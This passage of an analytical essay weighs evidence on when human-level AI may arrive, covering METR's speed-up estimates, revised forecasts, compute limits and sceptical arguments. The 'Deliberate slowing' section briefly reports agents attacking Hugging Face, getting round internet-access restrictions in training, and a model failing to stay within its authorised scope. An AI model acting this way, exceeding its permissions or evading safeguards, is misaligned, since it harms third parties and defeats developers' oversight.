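Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In February 2026, the median researcher said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an average answer of four times for Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the best internal model put their gain at about 12 times in informal polls on the company's messaging system, double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

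METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the company's as much. If the October figure were right and AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, Amdahl's formula would imply that AI had sped up only 45% of what determines progress. The rest might be waiting for experiments to run, agreeing on what to try next, or training the final model.

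The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict definition of a fourfold gain, in which AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level, and would have expected human-level AI much sooner if it had. Many respondents probably meant something weaker, such as how much longer the same output would have taken them without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days of work, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard was never worth that much time.

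People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that newer models do speed developers up, so the earlier slowdown no longer describes current tools. But METR also considers its trial method unreliable now, because some programmers refused to take part without AI and others held back the tasks on which it would help most. One told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. The measured speedup is therefore probably too small. The finding that people can be confidently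 wrong about their own productivity still stands, although it came from programmers working on familiar projects and may not apply equally to AI researchers.

Anthropic had also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the survey weak evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked the possibility, which now looks important, that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it.

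### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's study, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts based largely on it. They also put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

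They used several simple methods to date the superhuman AI researcher, all of which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude automates | Late 2027 |
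| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Weighing all of this, each member of the group now thinks the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought his median for the automated coder forward in April, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster than the three had expected.

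The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's data. An error in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's own ratings would affect several rows of the table at once. METR considers evidence like the staff productivity figures very weak, though these figures give the latest date in the table. Some of the methods are also conservative because they leave out the further speed-up that more automation would bring.

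February 2027 is the least reliable date. The group took a model that had given the observed speed-up a very low chance and discarded every run that did not match it. The few remaining runs have unusual settings, such as AI whose research taste already equalled a typical human researcher's in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times rather than 1.7, most of the discarded runs should match. The group does not yet know why its model was wrong, and says its analysis of the error is highly preliminary.

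The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. That seems a fairer reading of one company's partly secret data, especially since the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), had found that measured progress was slower than in the scenario.

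### Compute and the public record

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. A company that could suddenly run a million automated researchers would not have a million times as many chips, so the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, or find small experiments that predict the results of large ones. Economists describe this as how easily labour can substitute for compute. If it can substitute easily, automated research leads to rapid progress even on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, the number of chips limits progress.

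*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of the model, they substitute easily. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, more of one is of little use without more of the other. The two versions support opposite forecasts, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between them. METR observed more recently that compute seemed unlikely to stop progress at Anthropic within a year, but this concerns AI that assists human researchers. Demand for experiments could grow much faster once AI systems propose most of them.

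The public record also gives reason to doubt that AI is doubling the pace of research across the industry. Over the past year, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen only slightly faster than its earlier trend, and a doubling should have sped it up more. OpenAI's internal version has kept about the same pace, and only Anthropic's shows growth near 29 points a year. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change.

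Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its growth will slow once it draws level. It may instead be using AI in its research more effectively than other companies do. Or progress may be fastest everywhere in models that companies have not yet released, though OpenAI's internal figures give little support to that. Future releases should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's pace is real and lasting, its public models should gain nearly 30 points on its index over the next year.

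Naam's evidence that OpenAI's agents are falling behind the forecasts on real research supports the same conclusion. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings and METR's can therefore both be true, since progress could double on well-specified tasks at one company while agents improve slowly on messy research at another. But the feedback depends on how much AI helps with real research, so if agents remain weak at the messy parts, those parts will limit the speed-up even if benchmark scores rise very high.

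### From AI research to other fields

A superhuman AI researcher would have to do some open-ended work, because nobody gives AI researchers a list of the experiments worth running. An AI that chose experiments well would greatly weaken the objection about search. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Even so, AI research is an unusually favourable field. Experiments run on computers, many give a result within hours or days, and benchmark scores show whether an idea worked. Companies can also train models on their detailed records of past experiments. The 2030 target covers other fields too, and in most of them feedback is slower or harder to interpret. Automated researchers would help there only if they could find training methods that carry over to those fields, or collect the missing data faster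 than people can. The acceleration that METR measured does not show that they can do either, because the index consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers. The index might also miss real gains. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that progress in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to settle famous problems.

Amdahl's law applies to all the work needed to reach the target, as well as to a single research project. Suppose that at the pace of 2024–2025, AI would take another six years from the end of November 2026 to meet the 2030 target, reaching it in November 2032. The table gives the new date if AI speeds up all of the remaining work, or only half of it.

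| Speed-up | All of the work goes faster | Half of the work goes faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | March 2031 | January 2032 |
| 1.9 times | January 2030 | June 2031 |
| 3 times | November 2028 | November 2030 |

The six years are only an assumption, and a speed-up that kept growing would bring every date forward. With METR's central estimate, the 2030 claim comes true if AI speeds up the whole route, but is six months too early if AI speeds up only half of it. The slow half might consist of laboratory trials, waiting for markets or patients to respond, or getting experts to judge work that no program can score. Forecasters who accept every number in METR's study can still disagree about 2030 because they disagree about how much of the remaining work AI can speed up.

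## Weighing the arguments for a later date

People who expect human-level AI to arrive well after 2030 cite more than slow experiments and slow feedback. Some argue that current systems lack necessary abilities, that they fail in unfamiliar situations, or that machines cannot learn human-like thinking at all. Others expect developers to run short of money, chips, power and data, organisations to adopt AI slowly, or governments and companies to hold it back on purpose. Most of these arguments imply that AI should struggle with certain things, so results from 2026 help to test them.

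### What AI researchers doubted in 2025

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They thought AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. In an accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies.

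The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. In AAAI (2025), 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes to between 110 and 130 people.

The weaknesses the panel listed have changed at different rates. Leading models now finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, which requires substantial planning, but there is much less evidence that they can learn continuously. It is also hard to say whether the majority was right about scaling. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and built better harnesses. These changes could be called scaling, which would mean the majority underestimated current approaches, or new ideas, which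 would support its view. The question was also about method, not dates, so a respondent could believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to have it by 2028.

### Missing abilities

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it. An employee can remember in the second week a mistake made in the first, but a model starts each session with the same parameters, plus any notes its harness has saved. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student gets a single attempt before the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next, and nobody learns to play, however good the notes are. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, named the same weakness when he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

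Models also need far more examples than people do. A teenager has heard roughly 100 million words, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion word fragments, about 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text lacks most of what people learn through their senses.

Demis Hassabis accepts much of this criticism but still expects AGI soon. In an interview with Big Technology, he said AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory or more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once. In April 2026 he added consistent reasoning to the list. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he also said that systems could prove existing conjectures but could not invent their own. He asked whether a system could have invented Go, not just played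 it well.

If these abilities are missing and matter, AI should do well on work that a capable newcomer can finish in one go, and badly on work that takes weeks of learning on the job. There is good evidence for the first prediction. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which means that it can learn unfamiliar rules within a session, so the broad claim that models cannot learn from few examples is wrong. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context-management features, which suggests that better software can make up for some weaknesses in memory, at least in short games.

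Evidence on the second half is much thinner, but the delay can be roughly estimated from the tenfold difference in speed that METR allows for between newcomers and people who know a project. A model that can't gain this familiarity remains a newcomer, so its horizon may be up to ten times shorter when measured against an experienced colleague. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. The lack of continual learning could therefore delay human-level AI by only about a year, provided that general progress can make up for experience. The delay could be much longer if much of what an experienced employee knows can't be put into notes or worked out afresh.

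No AI has yet clearly produced the original conjectures that Hassabis asked for. OpenAI has not confirmed that its model posed any of the questions in its 722 manuscripts, and METR's staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed.

Turning a list of missing abilities into a date requires an estimate of how long each one will take to develop. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His date moved several years closer even though his list of gaps stayed much the same. The shift is only weak evidence, since he admits he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

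### Failure in unfamiliar situations

Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks work well on cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks more data and larger models let networks handle more cases but don't remove this fault. The fault would especially hurt performance on open-ended problems. Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that progress will not be rapid.

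Progress has not stalled, contrary to the boldest version of the argument, which Marcus made in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Second Thoughts gave a narrower example in 2025, when models could solve almost none of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, many of which take a person a few minutes. Models now do well on the test's harder successor.

But the more modest claim, that models remain unreliable, has held up well. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which counts against the idea that models fail whenever they leave familiar ground. But the model still failed about half the time on this problem. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reproduces OpenAI's own figures, in which it succeeded in 48% of single attempts at the largest amount of computation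 reported. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation that was. An agent running Claude Mythos also disproved the conjecture, by a different proof, but Anthropic has published no success rate for it.

In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes only computation, because someone can check the proof and run the model again. Errors do more harm in a long project where nobody checks each step. If a project has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole project correctly 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the system also notices and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99% of the time and the whole project right 82% of the time. A forecaster who takes Marcus's argument seriously should therefore look at both how often models make mistakes on unfamiliar work and how often they catch them.

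Published tests give little information about how well AI does messy work. METR scored how messy its original tasks were on a scale from 0 to 16. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts concluded that AI might improve more slowly at messy work, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than transistors. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks are consistent with this, as its agents still failed more than half of the 2–4 hour tasks in October 2026.

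### Attempts to prove that it is impossible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation. Their claim is that finding the right program is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow astronomically as the situations become more complex.

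They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She needs a program of limited size that does slightly better than chance:

share of situations with human-like behaviour ≥ chance level + ε

If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in a situation, the chance level is 1%. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too fast when situations become more complex. Dr Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time. The proof that she can't do this quickly is by contradiction:

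1. Suppose a fast learning method exists that always gives Dr Ingenia a good chance of finding such a program.
2. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program predicts that last digit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
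3. Run the learning method on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program beats chance, the first case holds. Otherwise the second does.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 3. The proof needs a method that can learn from any examples a computer can generate quickly, including deliberately scrambled ones. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, and almost no random string of symbols is something a person would say. Even if the hardest cases in a large family are intractable,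 a particular case may not be. The proof's reasoning would also imply that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is an easy task.

Guerzhoy accepts that human behaviour might still turn out to be too hard to learn, but a proof of this would have to define "human-like" precisely and use facts about how people behave. It would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning method. Some networks learn to recognise photographs easily because their design suits the structure of photographs, and a design that suits human thinking may or may not exist.

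The low pass mark creates another difficulty for the proof. Language models usually give sensible replies in ordinary conversation, and a random string of letters almost never would, so the models already beat chance there by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that performance must collapse as situations become more complex. But their theorem does not establish how complex situations must be before the collapse begins, and that level could be far beyond anything a human professional faces.

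"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" predicts that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like until someone tests them rigorously. Even if that is true, the 2030 target could still be met, because it requires good solutions, however the system reaches them. The prediction is also difficult to refute, because the paper tells anyone who finds an AI system very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". A fair test would need a standard that both sides accepted in advance.

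In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because building it would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately describe. They dispute the usual reply, that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. A forecaster does not need to settle that dispute. AI developers build systems that prove theorems without modeling a mathematician's brain, so even if the mind cannot be adequately modeled, that would not rule out a machine that solves the same problems.

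### Money, chips, power and data

Developers have improved AI partly by using ever more computation, with steeply diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls roughly as:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation to improve a model. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, using 10,000 times as much of it helped about as much as letting the model reason for 100 times as long. These figures mean that steady progress from computation requires spending to grow exponentially. AI need not stall soon, though, because small reductions in loss can bring large gains in useful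 ability.

Spending cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate they would spend about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. Physical limits may allow growth to continue almost until then. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that power and chip supplies would allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of the decade. Another group at Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, although automatically checked problems give them another source of training data.

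Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so results from 2026 can't refute his prediction. But they are evidence against predictions that the slowdown would have started by now, because neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's time horizon shows one.

A made-up example shows roughly how much a slowdown would matter. Suppose developers use four times as much computation each year and better software makes each unit three times as effective, so "effective" computation grows 12-fold a year. If growth in computation drops to 1.5-fold a year in January 2028, effective computation will grow only 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 61% of the old pace, so a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 6.6 months.

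In the earlier extrapolation, AI reached 80% success on METR's kind of task at a length of one work-year in March 2029. This slowdown moves the date to December 2029. That still meets the 2030 deadline but leaves time for fewer than two further doublings of task length. The 2030 claim would then hold only if the gap between METR's tasks and open-ended work were no more than a factor of about four, compared with 42 before. The example probably understates the delay, because software research needs computation for experiments and would probably slow down too.

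### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Companies that adopt AI likewise have to change procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators, and they will move slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

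Recent evidence from business fits this well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern among programmers. AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan.

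However, the argument from slow adoption is mainly about the effects of AI. Experts could establish that a system meets the 2030 target by giving it new problems and judging the answers, even if no company had bought it. Slow adoption would delay Cotra's self-sufficient AI population much more than it would delay this target. Anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a transformed economy should expect a later date than someone who uses it to mean an ability.

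Slow adoption can also delay the ability itself if systems have to learn from use. Developers of self-driving cars need years of driving to find rare dangers, and they can't put many cars on the road until they have shown the cars are safe. Law firms and hospitals may hold unwritten knowledge that AI can acquire only by working there. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest in the same fields as the argument about missing abilities, so counting both in full would count some of the delay twice.

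### Deliberate slowing

The two leading AI companies both held back some of their own work in 2026:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
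- In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.
- OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

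These measures probably had little effect on when AI reaches a given level of ability. A two-week pause is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time, and researchers can keep working on other things during it. METR's study of Anthropic covered August to October and still found progress about twice as fast as before. Shelving a release delays AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because the system has to be on sale, but it doesn't delay a target that accepts a demonstration inside a laboratory.

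A longer slowdown would have a much larger effect, and many forecasts leave it out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To see what this omits, suppose that Forecaster A's distribution, which gives a 43% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, also assumes no slowdown. If a slowdown costs one year, A's chance for 2030 falls to the original figure for 2029, which is 34%. If it costs three years, it falls to the figure for 2027, or 10%. With a 60% chance of no slowdown, 25% of a one-year delay and 15% of a three-year delay, the overall probability is:

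0.60 × 43% + 0.25 × 34% + 0.15 × 10% = 36%

This calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI improves. But the pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which capable agents did things their developers had not authorised. Faster progress will probably cause more such incidents and more pressure to act. A slowdown is therefore most likely in the futures where AGI would otherwise come earliest, so the probability for 2030 should be somewhat below 36%.

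It is very uncertain whether governments would impose a long slowdown. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A slowdown at one company would not delay the date much if its rivals kept going.

### The arguments and their tests

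| Argument | What it predicts | Result by late 2026 | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities | AI does badly on work that takes weeks of learning on the job | Models learn new rules within a session. Little evidence on learning over weeks | A model that improves over several months in an unfamiliar job as much as a new employee does |
| Failure in unfamiliar situations | Errors stay common and unpredictable on new, messy work | The claim that progress would stall failed. The claim about reliability holds | Success rates on new, messy projects as high as those of strong professionals, without human checking |
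| Impossibility | Human-like performance collapses as situations become more complex | The published proof has a serious gap. AI systems have solved much harder problems, but nobody has tested human-likeness by an agreed standard | A system that passes long, varied tests of human-likeness which sceptics designed in advance |
| Inputs running short | Progress slows from 2027 as spending, power or data reach their limits | No slowdown yet, but spending growth cannot last | Progress at the 2026 rate through 2029 despite much slower growth in computation |
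| Slow adoption | Economic effects trail ability by years or decades | Use is growing quickly, profits and finished products much less | Most large companies reorganising around AI, with large gains in output, within two or three years of its being able to do the work |
| Deliberate slowing | Pauses or laws delay AI by a year or more | Several short pauses and one shelved release, with no visible effect on the trend | Repeated serious incidents that lead to no pause longer than a few weeks |

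## Judging whether sensing and physical feedback are needed

Yann LeCun's complaint that text lacks most of what people learn through their senses is one form of an old view, that AI will not reach human level without senses or a body. People who hold this view may mean any of these claims:

- Thinking requires senses, so a system without them can't really think.
- Efficient learning requires sensory data, so a system trained mainly on text will need far too many examples, or never learn how the physical world works.
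- Discovery requires feedback from the world, because nobody can find out by reasoning alone whether a drug works.

Someone can reject the claim about thinking and still accept the one about discovery. The difference matters for a forecast because if thinking required senses, no amount of text would be enough, whereas a need for physical feedback would slow AI in some fields and hardly matter in others.

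### Whether thinking requires senses

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which a learner who knows no language gets a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of characters but finds only more strings, and never learns what any of them stands for.

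Harnad thought that perception grounds a basic set of symbols and that people can build the rest by combining them, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "horse with stripes", without seeing one. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls learning through perception direct grounding and learning through words indirect grounding. He also separates a Turing test of what a machine can do with words from a harder one, in which it must also match what people do with their bodies.

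Two other critics focused more on skill than on meaning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts rely on practical know-how that nobody can write down as facts and rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that researchers should first build machines that sense and act in the real world, then add more abstract abilities, roughly as evolution did. Both were criticizing programs with hand-written rules. Part of Dreyfus's objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples and don't need the know-how written down.

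In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images, and supposes that it thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems contradictory, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of thinking that rules it out. One of several candidates he considers is the theory that people build all their concepts out of sensory experience. The psychological evidence supports this for some concepts, such as red, but not for concepts such as two.

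A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red looks like or how to ride a bicycle, and it might lack part of our concept of space. Chalmers then supposes that it can read and write. It can now think about Barack Obama or water, because the words it receives come from people who have had contact with them, much as we can think about a historical figure we have only read about.

Chalmers's argument is a good reply to the claim that thinking strictly requires senses, but it gives little help to anyone trying to build a thinker without them. He accepts that a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never learn to think. He also argues only that a lack of senses doesn't show that language models don't think, not that they do.

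Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that training on human ratings can be enough to ground some text-only models, and that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that Harnad's problem is about only one of them, referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to something in the world. People who rate a model's answers reward the ones that fit the facts, so training favours internal states that track them.

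The dispute about meaning matters to a forecast only where it leads to predictions of failure. Chalmers quotes one such prediction, by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sensitive enough test. AI results in mathematics show that such failures do not extend to all difficult reasoning, but they leave open whether models fail where knowledge of the physical world matters.

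### How models rate words that people know through their bodies

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing how people and four language models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Some scales were not directly about the body, such as how exciting a word is. The sensory scales measured, for example, how much people experience "flower" by smelling, and the motor scales measured how much they experience it through actions of the torso or other parts of the body. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and the models got the same instructions as the people.

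People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the level of agreement between people as the standard. They counted a model as matching people on a scale unless they found credible evidence that it agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
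| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals support the claim that text gives a poor picture of what things feel like and how people handle them, but GPT-4's results are mixed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. However, GPT-4 could not touch or handle anything, and its ratings for touch and for actions of the hand and arm still agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other. One possible reason is that the model gives something like an average person's rating, and an average usually agrees with any one person better than another individual does.

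GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways unrelated to images, so the comparison can't show how much the images contributed. All four models are several generations old. More importantly, nobody has shown that the missing knowledge matters for solving problems. For example, a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when they experience a flower and still design a safe bridge. Still, the study is a reason to test AI separately on problems that people solve by picturing or handling things, such as working out why a machine part jams.

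Chalmers reports that OpenAI gave standardised tests, such as law exams, to a text-only version of GPT-4 and to one that could also take images, and the two usually scored the same or nearly the same. He expects such differences to stay small in powerful models, as long as the text-only model gets the same information in words.

### A four-year-old's eyes and a text corpus

Large models train on about 100,000 times as much language as a teenager has heard. The claim that efficient learning requires sensory data is based on this difference. LeCun thinks children manage with so little language because they learn most of what they know by watching and acting.

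LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of data that reaches a child's brain through the eyes with the amount of text used to train a model. His figures changed a good deal between *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) and *World Models* (2026).

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word fragments in the training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per fragment | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, in bytes** | **2 × 10¹³** | **9 × 10¹³** |
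| Seconds awake by age four (16,000 hours) | 58 million | 58 million |
| Fibres in the two optic nerves | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Visual input, in bytes** | **1.15 × 10¹⁵** | **1.15 × 10¹⁴** |
| Visual input ÷ text | 58 | 1.3 |

In 2024 LeCun said that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model. Since then he has cut his estimate of the data rate of each nerve fibre to a tenth, a change already in the slides of LeCun (2025), and the model's text has grown 4.5-fold. These changes reduce the child's lead to 1.3 times. LeCun still concludes that the child has seen more data, but the lead is now much smaller than the uncertainty about the nerve fibres.

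Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees at one moment looks almost the same as it did a moment earlier, while people have already condensed what they know into text. If 99% of the visual input could be predicted from the rest, and the text could be compressed to a quarter of its size, the text would contain about 20 times as much new information as the child's vision. These figures are made up, and the 99% may be too high, since the eye discards a lot before the signal reaches the optic nerve. But they show that either source could contain more new information, depending on how much of each is redundant.

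LeCun's answer, as Le (2025) relays it in *Model Distillation*, is that a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy, because without it there would be nothing to predict. That is a fair point about how such systems learn, but it means we can no longer use the number of bytes to judge whether the child or the model has received more useful data.

People born blind provide a better test. They receive almost none of the visual input in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn language, reason normally and often do well in demanding professions. Xu and colleagues cite studies showing that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. If vision explained why children need so few words, blind children should need far more, but they don't. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a similar point,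 and adds that a fair comparison would also count the images and video used to train current models.

Blind children learn efficiently, so the volume of visual data can't be the main reason people do. Inborn brain structure, a better way of learning, and the chance to act and observe the results are all more likely explanations. But blind children still hear, touch things and move about, so we can't conclude from their example that a mind could develop without any senses.

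Video is easy to get. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour, which is as long as a child is awake in its first four years. Researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a video model developed at Meta while LeCun worked there, on a million hours, about 60 times as much as the child sees. It still can't do what a four-year-old does. If AI lacks something that children have, the cause is probably how systems learn from video or their inability to act, not a shortage of video.

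### What world models have achieved

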